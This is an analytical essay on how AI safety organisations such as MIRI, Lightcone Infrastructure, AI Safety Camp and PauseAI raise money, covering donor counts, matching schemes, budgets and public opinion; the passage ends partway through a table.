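Participants in one study compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, and then said whether the difference between the first two or the last two was greater. Only 23% chose the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying. Most were thinking about the people who would die, and the first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second.

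Participants' answers depended on how the question was framed. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, 47% thought the step to extinction was the bigger one. The share was 50% when participants were reminded of the long-term consequences, and 77% when they were told that humanity would otherwise go on to have a very good future.

Fundraisers could therefore talk more about the future that people would lose. However, nobody in the study gave money, and it is easier to agree with a philosophical argument than to donate because of it. Salamon's appeal counted only people who were already alive, so it didn't depend on the argument about the future. That is probably the better approach with strangers, since almost everyone already agrees that killing 7 billion people would be terrible.

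### Worried, but about other things first

Public concern about AI is widespread enough to support a large campaign. In a survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. YouGov's polls that year found about four in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

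Four in ten American adults is roughly 100 million people, the number the dollar-a-year scheme needs. But people can express concern without giving anything. When Gallup asked Americans during 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, about 1% or fewer mentioned advances in technology. They mentioned inflation, immigration and the government far more often.

Pew's respondents also had several different worries. About half expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships. A parent who fears that chatbots will stop her son from making friends may not want to pay for research on whether a model hides its goals. An appeal that opens with her worry could mislead her if her donation funds alignment research, much as the Craigslist plan might have misled people who thought they were helping sick children.

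### What has been tested for this cause

The evidence from AI safety is mostly a record of which fundraising drives succeeded or failed, so it can't separate the effect of one appeal from another. The institute's successful drives of 2011 offered a match, but they also had deadlines, progress reports and an audience that had been reading Yudkowsky for years. Nobody can tell how much the match contributed, because there was no similar group of people who weren't offered one.

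People have tested messages about AI risk by measuring opinions, and the Reddit advertisements that cost as little as 10 cents a click show that some wording attracts attention. But no published experiment seems to have assigned AI-risk appeals at random and compared how much people gave. Nobody knows, for example, whether readers give more after seeing "eight lives per dollar" than after reading a plain description of a research project, or whether they stop believing the charity.

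To detect an increase in the response rate like Karlan and List's, from 1.8% to 2.2%, a charity would need to send each version of its letter to about 20,000 people, by the same rule of thumb that applies to Wikipedia's banners. Ordinary fundraising emails produce one gift per 2,000 messages, so detecting the same proportional increase would take more than 700,000 recipients per version. Few AI safety groups can email that many people, so a useful experiment would probably require several of them to share their lists.

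Past donors are the best people to test first, because they give often enough for a smaller test to be informative, and the matching experiments suggest that active supporters are most likely to respond. A group with an SFF pledge could tell a random half of them about the match and tell the other half only that SFF supports its work.

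## MIRI's fundraisers, 2013 to 2026

The Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI in 2013 and kept asking its supporters for money once or twice a year. MIRI usually published how much it raised and how many people gave, so these figures give a rough count of its supporters over more than a decade.

MIRI's fundraisers grew quickly at first. The winter 2011–12 fundraiser was only about 20% funded in late December but closed in February with $143,049 from 101 donors, according to MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012). The summer 2013 fundraiser brought in $400,000 from "dozens of donors", according to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013). A few hours before it ended, MIRI wrote on Facebook that it was $555 short, and Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount eight minutes later.

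MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) reports that the fundraiser brought in a little over $400,000 from more than 100 donors. Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall provided $200,000 in matching funds, according to MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014), so the other donors probably gave at most about $2,000 each on average.

That summer MIRI also received over 850,000 units of Stellar, a cryptocurrency that Jed McCaleb launched during the drive. The gifts came from more than 3,000 Stellar accounts, an average of about 280 units each. There were about thirty times as many accounts as ordinary donors, though some people may have had several accounts. Perhaps people part more easily with a new currency of doubtful value than with dollars. MIRI left these gifts out of the matching drive and warned that their market value was unstable.

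### The number of donors

| Drive | Goal | Raised | Donors | Mean per donor | Largest gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | Five targets, $250,000 to $6M | $631,957 | 263 | $2,400 | At least $25,000 |
| Winter 2015 | no figure | $351,298 | 175 | $2,000 | no figure |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000 | $589,248 | 251 | $2,350 | no figure |
| December 2017 | Three targets, $625,000 to $1.25M | $2,504,625 | 358 | $7,000 | $763,970 |
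| Winter 2018 | $500,000, then $1.2M | $951,817 | 348 | $2,740 | no figure |
| December 2019 | $1M | $601,120 | 259 | $2,320 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| December 2025 | $4.4M, plus a $1.6M match | $1,802,437 | About 350 | $5,150 | no figure |

The summer 2015 figures come from Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director. One reader of the version he posted on LessWrong, *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015), reported giving $25,000, to which an employer would add $6,000. The figures for that winter come from MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), and those for the next year from MIRI's revised count (2016).

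The 2017 and 2018 totals include matching money, but the 2025 total does not. With SFF's $1.6 million match, the 2025 drive raised $3.4 million and was the largest in MIRI's history. Without matching money, the 2017 drive raised more, about $2.2 million against $1.8 million in 2025, even before adjusting for the rise of nearly a third in American prices between the two drives.

The number of donors grew by about a third between the summer 2015 drive and the December 2025 one. Even that may overstate the growth, because MIRI ran two drives in 2015. If nobody gave to both, 438 people gave that year, more than in 2025. The 2017 drive also had slightly more donors than the 2025 one, although it was held five years before ChatGPT's release.

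MIRI had become far better known by 2025. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to MIRI's December appeal (MIRI 2025), the book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and their interviews drew millions of views. MIRI had 195 new donors in that month's drive. If only a million people came across the book or the interviews, including every new donor, about one in 5,000 gave.

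These counts are too low, because MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one person in both 2019 and 2025. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* mentions many more anonymous donors than in earlier years and suggests new privacy laws as the reason. But even for the number of donors to have doubled since 2017, more than 350 people would have had to give anonymously in December 2025.

According to *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, 4,872 people and organisations have given since MIRI began, an average of nearly 190 new contributors a year. The 2025 drive attracted about that many in a month. MIRI presumably gained others during the rest of 2025, but the bestseller does not seem to have greatly increased the number of new donors.

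### What the averages hide

MIRI published enough detail about the 2017 drive to show who gave the money. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the gifts that MIRI itemised.

| Source | Donors | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | 1 | $763,970 | 31% |
| Three other named gifts above $50,000 | 3 | $526,826 | 21% |
| Match from three poker players | 3 | $300,000 | 12% |
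| Gifts of $5,000 to $50,000 | 42 | $631,595 | 25% |
| Gifts of $500 to $5,000 | 75 | $113,556 | 5% |
| Gifts under $500 and other money | About 234 | $168,678 | 7% |

Donors gave about $7,000 on average, but roughly two-thirds gave less than $500. Even if each of these smaller donors had given $500, they would have supplied only $117,000, under 5% of the total. The rest of the last row probably came from employers who matched their staff's gifts. MIRI therefore had a few hundred small donors, but it would have comfortably passed its highest target of $1.25 million without them.

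Losing Buterin would have mattered much more, since his gift was larger than the total raised in the summer 2015 drive. MIRI wrote in its review of the 2019 drive that one to four large donors strongly affected the results each year and that many of them gave only once or irregularly. Nobody gave more than $100,000 in 2019, and the drive fell well short of its goal.

### Cryptocurrency prices

Cryptocurrency, mainly Bitcoin and Ethereum, made up about 66% of the money in the 2017 drive, or roughly $1.65 million. Prices then fell, and according to MIRI cryptocurrency made up only about 6% of the money in 2018, or some $57,000. All other giving rose slightly, from about $850,000 to $895,000, so the fall in cryptocurrency gifts explains the whole drop in the total. The number of donors fell by only ten.

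Higher cryptocurrency prices made a small number of supporters much richer. In May 2017, months before the drive, a donor gave MIRI Ethereum worth $1.01 million. Buterin had given $5.4 million by April 2026, about six-sevenths of it outside the 2017 drive.

Some donors told MIRI in 2019 that they were waiting for a better Ethereum price before giving again. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says that cryptocurrency markets were also down in late 2025 and suggests that this reduced gifts. If prices rise, MIRI could have another year like 2017 without persuading anyone new.

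### A match that rewards the number of donors

Matching money made up about 37% of the 2018 total. One of the matches, run by the cryptocurrency company WeTrust, gave small donors unusual weight. It used a version of a method devised by Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. In the standard version, the organiser takes the square root of each gift, adds up the roots, and squares the result:

**Funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²**

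Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the individual gifts. A charity that receives a single gift of $100 gets no match, while one that receives a hundred gifts of $1 gets $9,900 in matching money, for a total of $10,000. If the pool is too small to pay every charity in full, the organiser can scale all the matches down.

In WeTrust's event, MIRI received 64 qualifying gifts worth 147.8 ether, the currency of Ethereum. The Lupus Foundation came second, with 22 gifts worth 23.9 ether. MIRI's donors gave six times as much as the Lupus Foundation's, but if each charity's gifts had been equal in size, the standard formula would have entitled MIRI to about 18 times as much. MIRI received over 91% of the matching pool.

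MIRI got about $31,000 from the whole event, about 3% of what it raised in the drive. The method would do more for small donors if a funder like SFF used it with a bigger pool, but the funder would have to check people's identities, because someone who splits $100 equally among four accounts raises the formula's result from $100 to $400.

MIRI's supporters did better on Facebook, where speed mattered more than the number of donors. On Giving Tuesday in 2018, Facebook and PayPal offered charities $7 million in matching funds, which ran out in about 16 seconds. By then, eleven MIRI donors had made 20 donations worth $40,072. The next year the matching funds lasted 14 seconds, and MIRI raised a fifth of its 2019 total in one minute. A few well-prepared donors secured matching money for MIRI that would otherwise have gone to other charities.

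### From research to public warning

In 2015, Soares told donors what MIRI could do at each of his five targets. For $250,000 it could hire one to three more researchers, and for $6 million it could build a second research team. The drive passed the $500,000 target, meant to expand the team to ten. The *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) said an extra $75,000 a year would probably let MIRI try out one more researcher over the next 18 months. About 32 donors giving that year's average would have provided the money.

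By 2019 MIRI was keeping its research private by default, so donors had less information about it. Several told MIRI that they disagreed with this policy or could not judge the work without seeing more of it. MIRI also thought some donors might have decided it needed their money less now that its budget was bigger. Others had taken well-paid jobs in order to give, then left them to work directly on AI risk or other causes.

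MIRI held no fundraisers for the next six years, because it had received generous support in 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, had given it more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's list shows a total of $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy by April 2026, so the funder seems to have given little after mid-2022.

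MIRI then shifted its work, and its appeals to donors, to communications and policy, while continuing a small amount of technical research. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. At the end of that year, it had enough money for about two more years but was unsure who would fund it after that (MIRI, 2024).

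The 2025 appeal was therefore mostly for advocacy and policy research. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach, $2.3 million on research and $2.6 million on operations. Most of the research was on questions such as how governments could verify an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned, so it would not fund any of this work.

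When MIRI (2025) posted an appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked for a list of its past work and budgets. The commenter thought secrecy might be acceptable to large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI wanted donors who would back varied experiments, many of which would fail, and that people who wanted to buy "a specific known product" should send it less. The reply was candid, but most people who give $20 to a charity probably want to know roughly what it will pay for.

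### The December 2025 drive

MIRI wanted $6 million, including the match, because it expected to end the year with $10 million and aimed to keep two years' spending in reserve. Its donors gave $1.8 million, about 41% of the $4.4 million it had hoped to get from them.

The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each, and the 195 new donors gave the other 38%, about $3,500 each. The new donors' average is high for people who had just learned about the subject from a bestselling book, though a few large gifts could account for it.

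MIRI retained its old donors unusually well. If 66% of its 259 donors from 2019 had given again each year, the usual rate for repeat online donors, only about 21 would still have been giving in 2025. MIRI had 155 returning donors that year, though the comparison is inexact because they came from all earlier years, not just 2019. Evans and Schwall, who helped fund the 2014 match, were still among the larger donors.

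MIRI describes the $1.8 million as coming from "small donors", but about 50 of them gave roughly $5,000 or more. Excluding anonymous donors, there were about 300 others. If each had given $1,000, they would have supplied $300,000, or 17% of the donations. Their actual share was probably lower.

The 2017 results allow a rough guess at how much each group gave in 2025. In 2017, donors who gave less than $5,000 averaged at most about $750. If the 300 smaller donors averaged the same amount in 2025, they gave about $220,000 in total, and the other 50 averaged more than $30,000 each. On that assumption, most of the drive's money came from people who were well off but far from being major donors.

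The money also came late. MIRI had received $514,853 before Christmas Day, and $582,427, nearly a third of the total, arrived on 31 December alone. Without that last day's gifts, donations would have reached about $1.22 million, about $380,000 short of the amount needed for the full match. Under SFF's terms, the last day's donors probably did release another $380,000 in matching funds.

Donors' gifts to the drive were enough to cover less than three months of MIRI's planned 2026 spending. Ten years earlier, the summer and winter drives had supplied about three-quarters of the $1.3 million MIRI received that year. MIRI would have needed about 1,550 donors giving the 2025 average to cover its full 2026 budget.

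### $12.9 million from two people

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of the money, but in January an anonymous donor contacted it and offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together, the two gifts were about seven times what the 350 donors had given in December.

The public drive almost certainly helped to bring in the $2.9 million, because MIRI had publicly announced a goal and missed it, which gave a rich donor an obvious amount to contribute. In January, MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million in donations. With the match added, it was about $2.8 million short of its goal, close to what the donor offered.

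By the same reasoning, some of the last gifts in December may have saved the anonymous donor money. If people had given another $500,000 after the match ran out, the donor might have offered $500,000 less, and MIRI would have ended up with the same amount. But nobody giving in December could have known this, and the donor might not have made the offer without a respectable total.

There is much less reason to credit the drive with Moskovitz's gift. MIRI has not published his reasons, and his $10 million did not fill a gap in the appeal, because the anonymous donor had already done so. He also knew about MIRI long before, through Open Philanthropy's grants. He may have learned from the drive that MIRI needed funds, or that hundreds of people still supported it after its change of direction. The book may have done more than the drive to persuade him.

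If the drive raised the chance of the $10 million gift by even ten percentage points, that was worth $1 million on average, more than half of what the drive's donors gave. But MIRI might have had the same influence on Moskovitz by sending him its budget and asking for money.

The donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, so it had little need for another appeal at the end of 2026. In early December, the latest posts on its updates page did not include a new fundraiser. In November, MIRI had launched a campaign to reach the public, with outdoor advertising in New York and a video about superintelligence that it planned to show in cinemas.

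LessWrong user rcc doubted in *rcc's Shortform* (2026) that the video would persuade anyone new to the subject. The video did not define superintelligence or explain why it might kill people, so viewers would have to visit the website for the argument. Another reader thought the video was fine, because plenty of people already distrusted AI companies.

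## Lightcone and AI Safety Camp: asking users to pay

Lightcone Infrastructure and AI Safety Camp could ask people to pay for something they had already used, whereas MIRI's donors may never notice the results of the work they fund. Lightcone, based in Berkeley, California, runs the discussion site LessWrong; the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post technical work; and Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and courses. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers to the field into small teams that spend three months on a part-time online project. Both appealed to individuals because grants had become hard to get.

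### How Lightcone lost its large funders

Lightcone Infrastructure used to rely mainly on the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. In its appeal at the end of 2024, it explained what had happened to each funder.

The Future Fund collapsed with Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, and the bankruptcy estate sued to recover the fund's grants. Lightcone returned about half of its grant money and spent another 15% on legal fees.

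Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for most of them. By late 2024, Good Ventures no longer accepted recommendations to fund Lightcone. According to Lightcone, the foundation had ruled out almost any "rationality community building", meaning support for the people around LessWrong who try to reason better and often worry about AI. The rule applied even if this was only a small part of an organisation's work. Lightcone believed Good Ventures wanted to protect Moskovitz's reputation.

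Eli Rose, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, partly confirmed this in the comments. He wrote that Good Ventures had left the area before his team decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, and that he didn't know what the team would have decided. He also thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for bringing people and knowledge into AI safety. Lightcone therefore had good grounds for telling users that poor results were not the reason it lost the money.

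SFF kept giving to Lightcone, but less than it might have. About half of the evaluators who recommend SFF's grants could not recommend Lightcone, often because they were friends with its staff. Jaan Tallinn and an associated company had also provided $1.7 million towards the FTX settlement as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF's evaluators recommend for Lightcone until it has worked off $1.29 million of that advance.

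Lightcone very roughly estimated that it had about a sixth of its old funding left. Its spending fell from about $8 million a year to $3 million. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb helped it through the change by giving $1 million each.

### What the money pays for

Lightcone published this budget for 2025:

| Item | Expected cost or income |
|---|---|
| Six core staff | $1.4M |
| Lighthaven upkeep, including its own staff | $1.6M |
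| Interest on Lighthaven | $1.0M |
| Other software and accounting staff | $330,000 |
| Web hosting and software | $120,000 |
| Total cost | $4.45M |
| Income from Lighthaven | $2.55M |
| Left for donors to cover | $1.9M |

Lightcone had also put off paying a year's interest on its loan for Lighthaven, so it actually needed about $3 million. It had bought the site, then a hotel, for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. The loan came from a company owned by Tallinn, so he is both a major donor to Lightcone and its main creditor.

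Users already pay for most of Lighthaven. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that event organisers and other customers brought in about $3.2 million in 2025, slightly more than the $3.1 million in donations it used that year. LessWrong is free to read and has no advertising. Lightcone estimated that advertisements would earn about $40,000 a year from LessWrong's 20 million page views, while the site costs over $1 million.

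### Two drives

| | Drive to fund 2025 | Drive to fund 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | $3M | $2M to continue as before, $3M to expand |
| Result | Over $2.1M | At least $1.46M |
| Donors | About 600 | no figure |
| Mean per donor | About $3,500 | no figure |

The first drive closed in January 2025. It missed its goal but raised more than $2 million. With less than that, Lightcone would probably have had to close or make very deep cuts. During the second drive, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said he expected to shut the organization down and start selling Lighthaven if the drive raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 by June 2026. The total was probably higher because some donors gave in other ways.

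SFF also promised to add 12.5 cents to each dollar donated, up to $325,000. Lightcone had applied for 25 cents, but the settlement halved it. The withheld half counts towards what Lightcone owes, so each dollar donated apparently also cleared 12.5 cents of the advance. On $1.46 million in donations, SFF would have paid about $182,000.

#### Who gave?

Lightcone has not published how much its largest donors gave. In the first drive, a donor called drethelin gave $150,000, another person gave $100,000, and a couple gave roughly $50,000. Together, these gifts made up about 14% of the money raised. Unless there were much larger gifts that nobody mentioned, Lightcone depended less on one person than MIRI did in 2017, when Buterin gave 31% of the money in its drive.

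But small donors cannot have supplied much of the total. If 500 of the 600 donors had each given $1,000, they would have contributed less than a quarter of it. The title of the second appeal jokingly asked for a bitcoin, which led one reader to wonder whether Lightcone really wanted gifts of $20. Habryka replied that Lightcone largely relied on "substantial private donations", not on a huge number of very small ones.

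The rewards also encouraged larger gifts. In the second drive, people who gave more than $1,000 could get a T-shirt and a place on an online donor list. More than $2,000 earned a plaque at Lighthaven, and more than $20,000 put the donor's name on a meeting room, gazebo or other structure. Drethelin had a garden named after him for at least two years. In the first drive, Lightcone had offered a plaque on a bench for $1,000, but so many people wanted one that it ran short of benches and doubled the price.

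#### How much does a user owe?

Lightcone asked people to give back if its work had changed their thinking or careers, including people who couldn't afford to give at the time. Many donors said this was why they gave. One person who had moved from mathematics to AI safety research credited LessWrong with a good part of their higher income and donated $5,000.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000. He tried to choose an amount that would fund at least LessWrong if everyone who used it followed a similar rule. About 670 people giving that much would cover Lightcone's $2 million. He thought money beyond what Lightcone needed to avoid large cuts would probably do more good elsewhere, so he treated the gift partly as paying his share.

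Another donor almost gave $10 but gave $1,000 after thinking about it for some time. He considered what he had gained from LessWrong, how he would feel if it closed, and whether he was relying on others to pay. A commenter who read his account and didn't have $1,000 to spare gave $10.

This kind of appeal can also make people feel guilty about keeping money they need. One user with a large medical bill and a recent pay cut worried about being a free rider. Habryka advised a symbolic gift and told the user to build up savings first.

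### Is Lightcone worth the price?

Some readers thought Lightcone paid its staff too much. The six core employees cost about $230,000 each, including taxes, insurance, food and office space, so normal salaries were about a quarter lower. A commenter suggested cutting salaries in half, and Habryka replied that Lightcone had already been doing so for the previous six to eight months. He had also given up his own salary and donated about $300,000 to keep the organisation going.

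Another commenter thought a website like LessWrong could run for a tenth or even a hundredth of $1.4 million. Habryka answered that cheap, unmoderated forums usually decline, and that no existing software does what LessWrong does. Hosting is a small part of the cost. Lightcone expected its core staff to spend about 65% of their time in 2025 on LessWrong, which comes to roughly $900,000. So the disagreement is mostly about how many developers and moderators the site needs. It probably needs more moderation than it used to, because new posts more than tripled in 2025 and many broke its rules on AI-written text.

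The best evidence of Lightcone's value comes from surveys of people doing promising work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy asked them what had helped them enter the field or do better work, then weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be. In the 2020 survey, LessWrong cost about $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum.

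Rose warned that the surveys reached people who had mostly benefited and did not properly count harm. He also thought returns on extra funding would diminish faster at LessWrong than at many other groups, since users write most of the content. A donation that helps prevent a shutdown may therefore achieve much more per dollar than one that pays for another feature.

#### Paying for the parts you don't use

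Donors could not pay for only one of Lightcone's projects. One reader wanted to support Lighthaven but wasn't sure LessWrong did more good than independent blogs. Another valued LessWrong but doubted it needed more features. Some users disliked Lightcone's work on the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the US Democratic Party to moderate its positions.

Habryka argued that reserving gifts for LessWrong would not affect how Lightcone spent its money overall. If Lightcone plans to spend $1 million on the site and receives $400,000 for that purpose, it can move $400,000 of its other money to Lighthaven. He still encouraged donors to say which projects they preferred, and they could also stop giving. The person who gave $100,000 to the first drive gave nothing to the second, partly because Lightcone had taken on projects that didn't excite them. Replacing that gift would take about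 29 average donors.

Lighthaven's choice of customers caused a sharper dispute. Mikhail Samin, whose objections Lightcone quoted in its appeal, wrote that he knew people who regretted donating after they learned more about its policies. A commenter complained that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken at Lighthaven, and compared donating to the venue with donating to a hotel. Habryka replied that he looked for customers whose work he valued and would charge a large premium for an event that seemed harmful, but he refused to stop customers from inviting speakers he disagreed with. That policy may be sensible for a place meant for debate, but donors who give to keep AI companies in check could reasonably want a stricter one.

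### AI Safety Camp's smaller appeal

AI Safety Camp needed far less money than Lightcone. In early 2025, it told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that it could not continue without private donors, and listed what different amounts would fund.

| Raised | What the camp would do |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | Support 10 projects, without a full edition |
| $40,000 | Run its eleventh edition, with 25 projects |
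| $70,000 | Pay a third organiser and host 35 projects |
| $300,000 | Add stipends for participants and host 40 projects |

The camp also had about $21,000 left from earlier editions. With $40,000 more, it could pay its two organisers $30,500 each, and each project would cost about $2,400. The average gift to Lightcone's first drive would have paid for more than one such project.

Most of the $300,000 would go to participants. The camp pays stipends of $1,500 to team leaders and $1,000 to other members who say they need one. It argued that the stipends let young researchers work on their projects without taking side jobs, and estimated that the extra $230,000 would support more than 150 people.

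To show that the camp worked, the organisers listed alumni who had found jobs in AI safety or founded organisations. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, thought he would otherwise have entered the field full-time at least a year later. Projects that began at the camp later received about $1.4 million in grants. This is encouraging, although about half the money came from SFF, so the figure partly reflects one funder's judgement. Many alumni might also have entered AI safety without the camp.

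#### Three donors

SFF later offered to match gifts to AI Safety Camp dollar for dollar, up to $110,000. The camp told donors on its donation page that SFF would later spend any unused matching funds elsewhere.

By April 2026 the page showed $20,000 in donations. Two donors had given $15,000 between them for projects on stopping or pausing AI, and a third had given $5,000 for any purpose. If SFF matched all of it, the camp received $40,000 and missed out on another $90,000 in matching money. It is unclear whether any of the three donors had taken part in the camp.

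The camp had already chosen projects for its next edition, the eleventh, when it wrote the matched appeal. One organiser had accepted 19 of 31 research proposals, and the other was preparing 10 projects on stopping or pausing AI. That made 29, more than the 25 the camp had promised for $40,000. The edition therefore probably did not depend on the matched drive. SFF's money was for stipends, teams' expenses and a $10,000 pay rise, while the gifts would mostly go towards future salaries and reserves.

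#### Letting donors choose

A commenter on the earlier appeal said the camp's wide range of projects made it harder to fund, because some people would pay for technical research but not advocacy, and others the reverse. An organiser replied that more than half of the staff's time went on general communications and logistics, which every team needed. The camp had also avoided separate appeals because they could set its participants against each other.

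By the time of the matched drive, the camp had changed its policy to let donors who gave at least $5,000 choose which area to fund. Three-quarters of the money on the page came with such a choice. Habryka's argument that reserved gifts change nothing is weaker here, because the camp had so little other money to move between areas. But smaller donors, such as a former participant giving $50, could not choose.

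### Why Lightcone's users gave more

| | Lightcone's first drive | AI Safety Camp's matched drive |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | $3M | $110,000 |
| Raised, before any match | Over $2.1M | $20,000 |
| Share of goal | About 70% | 18% |
| Donors | About 600 | 3 |

Lightcone's users had more money than AI Safety Camp's participants and more reminders to give. Many of them work in technology or have been in AI safety for years, while people usually join the camp at the start of their careers. If 150 former participants split the $40,000 for an edition, each would pay about $267, which is a lot for someone who needed a $1,000 stipend to take part. Participants also leave after three months, while LessWrong's regular users keep coming back and saw the first drive's progress on the front page.

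Well-known supporters helped Lightcone reach people beyond its own sites. Scott Alexander, who had given it $100,000 in 2023, passed on an appeal in *Open Thread 413* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and reminded readers that Lightcone maintained things they used. Zvi Mowshowitz, another popular blogger, praised both Lightcone and AI Safety Camp, and both quoted him. He called Lightcone his "clear number one" and disclosed that he was on the board of its former parent organisation.

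Praise alone was not enough to fill a crowdfunding page. On Manifund's website, Lightcone Infrastructure raised $82,005 towards a separate goal of $1 million.

### How far gratitude can stretch

Lightcone estimated that LessWrong has between 3,000 and 30,000 active users by the standards of commercial websites. If all 600 donors were among them, between 2% and 20% of active users gave. Even 2% is a high participation rate. To raise $2 million a year, Lightcone would need an average of $67 per active user if there are 30,000, or $667 if there are 3,000.

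The first drive raised about $105 per thousand of LessWrong's annual page views, roughly 120 times what Wikipedia's foundation receives per thousand. Some of the money was for Lighthaven, so the comparison overstates LessWrong's lead, but the gap is still very large. If LessWrong's readers gave at Wikipedia's rate, the site would receive about $17,000 a year, less than it could earn from advertising.

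Most of LessWrong's visitors get little from the site. In the figures Lightcone used for its estimates, about 3 million people spent a total of 12 million minutes there in a year, an average of four minutes each. The website for *AI 2027*, which Lightcone designed, had about 5 million visitors in 2025, who stayed for an average of nine minutes. Few people will feel that they owe $3,500, or even $10, for nine minutes of reading.

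At LessWrong's donation rate per page view, the field would need nearly 50 communities of that size to raise $100 million a year. Some of its existing communities share donors. Lightcone and MIRI held drives at the same time in December 2025, and one Australian reader planned to give $2,000 to MIRI and $1,000 to Lightcone.

Lightcone has also started recruiting much richer donors. Its new grant programme, described in Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, helps funders find projects and share the cost. The suggested minimum is $50,000, about 14 times the average gift to Lightcone's first drive. Moskovitz backs the programme, although Good Ventures had stopped funding Lightcone. In 2024 Habryka said he had not felt comfortable applying to another grant programme that Lightcone ran, so the new one may not pay for Lightcone's own projects, such as LessWrong.

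## PauseAI: a campaign paid for by supporters

PauseAI asks people to donate to its campaign and lets them join it. Joep Meindertsma founded it in May 2023 to press for a halt to the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems (frontier AI) until people know how to keep them under control. Its supporters hold protests, write to politicians and run local groups, so it is the closest the field has come to a mass-membership organisation.

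PauseAI spends donations on advocacy rather than research. It tells donors that their money goes to volunteers' projects and stipends, national chapters, events, software, advertising and legal costs.

Two separate organisations use the name PauseAI. One, sometimes called PauseAI Global, is a Dutch foundation that coordinates chapters in other countries and says it has had charity status since February 2024. The other, PauseAI US, has its own leaders, staff and bank account.

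### Less than $200,000 a year

PauseAI had spent under $600,000 across more than 15 countries since 2023, according to da Rui and Fournes's June 2026 appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. That is less than $200,000 a year, or about $13,000 per country. MIRI expected to spend at least 40 times that annual total in 2026.

PauseAI costs little to run because most of the people who work for it are volunteers. Maxime Fournes, now its chief executive, volunteered full-time for two years, mostly building the French chapter. In the discussion of the appeal, a software developer wrote that he had quit his job and been volunteering full-time since March. His work is worth as much to PauseAI as donations of $10 a month from 300 people, if it would otherwise have paid someone $36,000 a year to do it.

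Da Rui and Fournes don't say how much of the $600,000 came from small gifts. The known sources were large. In 2025 PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and advertised four paid jobs. FLI has not done much fundraising since Vitalik Buterin's gift, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. A volunteer paid for PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026. The new appeal was partly to hire a fundraiser so that PauseAI would be "never again one grant away from closing", which suggests that small gifts had not been enough to keep it going.

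PauseAI had wanted to grow much faster. In an earlier plan, it reported about €90,000 in the bank and described what it could do with another €200,000, €600,000 or more than €1.2 million. It has spent less than €600,000 in total over three years.

In June 2026 PauseAI expected to run out of money in October. Fournes later wrote in the comments that a "significant donation" should keep it going for another two months, until about December. If PauseAI was spending $300,000 a year, two months would cost $50,000, or a year of $10 monthly donations from 417 people. He was confident he would find more money in time and planned to return to a volunteer-run structure if he could not. PauseAI does not seem to have published an update on its finances since.

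Many of the campaign's volunteers would continue without that money. A director of PauseAI Australia said his chapter did not depend on the global organisation's funding, though it would welcome the support. Donors are therefore paying mainly for staff who train and coordinate volunteers.

### 2,500 people at $10 a month

Da Rui and Fournes described what PauseAI would do at three levels of funding. The table shows how many people would have to give $10 a month to fund each level. The last column allows for Stripe's standard card fee.

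| Yearly budget | What it would pay for | Donors needed | Donors needed after card fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team and two training conferences | 2,500 | 2,660 |
| $1 million | Policy, operations and fundraising directors, two more regional organisers, and money for new chapters | 8,330 | 8,860 |
| $3.5 million | Five regional organisers instead of two, lobbyists in several countries, a content team and paid advertising | 29,170 | 31,000 |

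The smallest budget needs about as many people as already apply to volunteer with PauseAI, which is around 200 a month, or 2,400 a year. The other counts below come from different years and use different definitions, so they should not be added together.

| Supporters | Number | Monthly gift from each to raise $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
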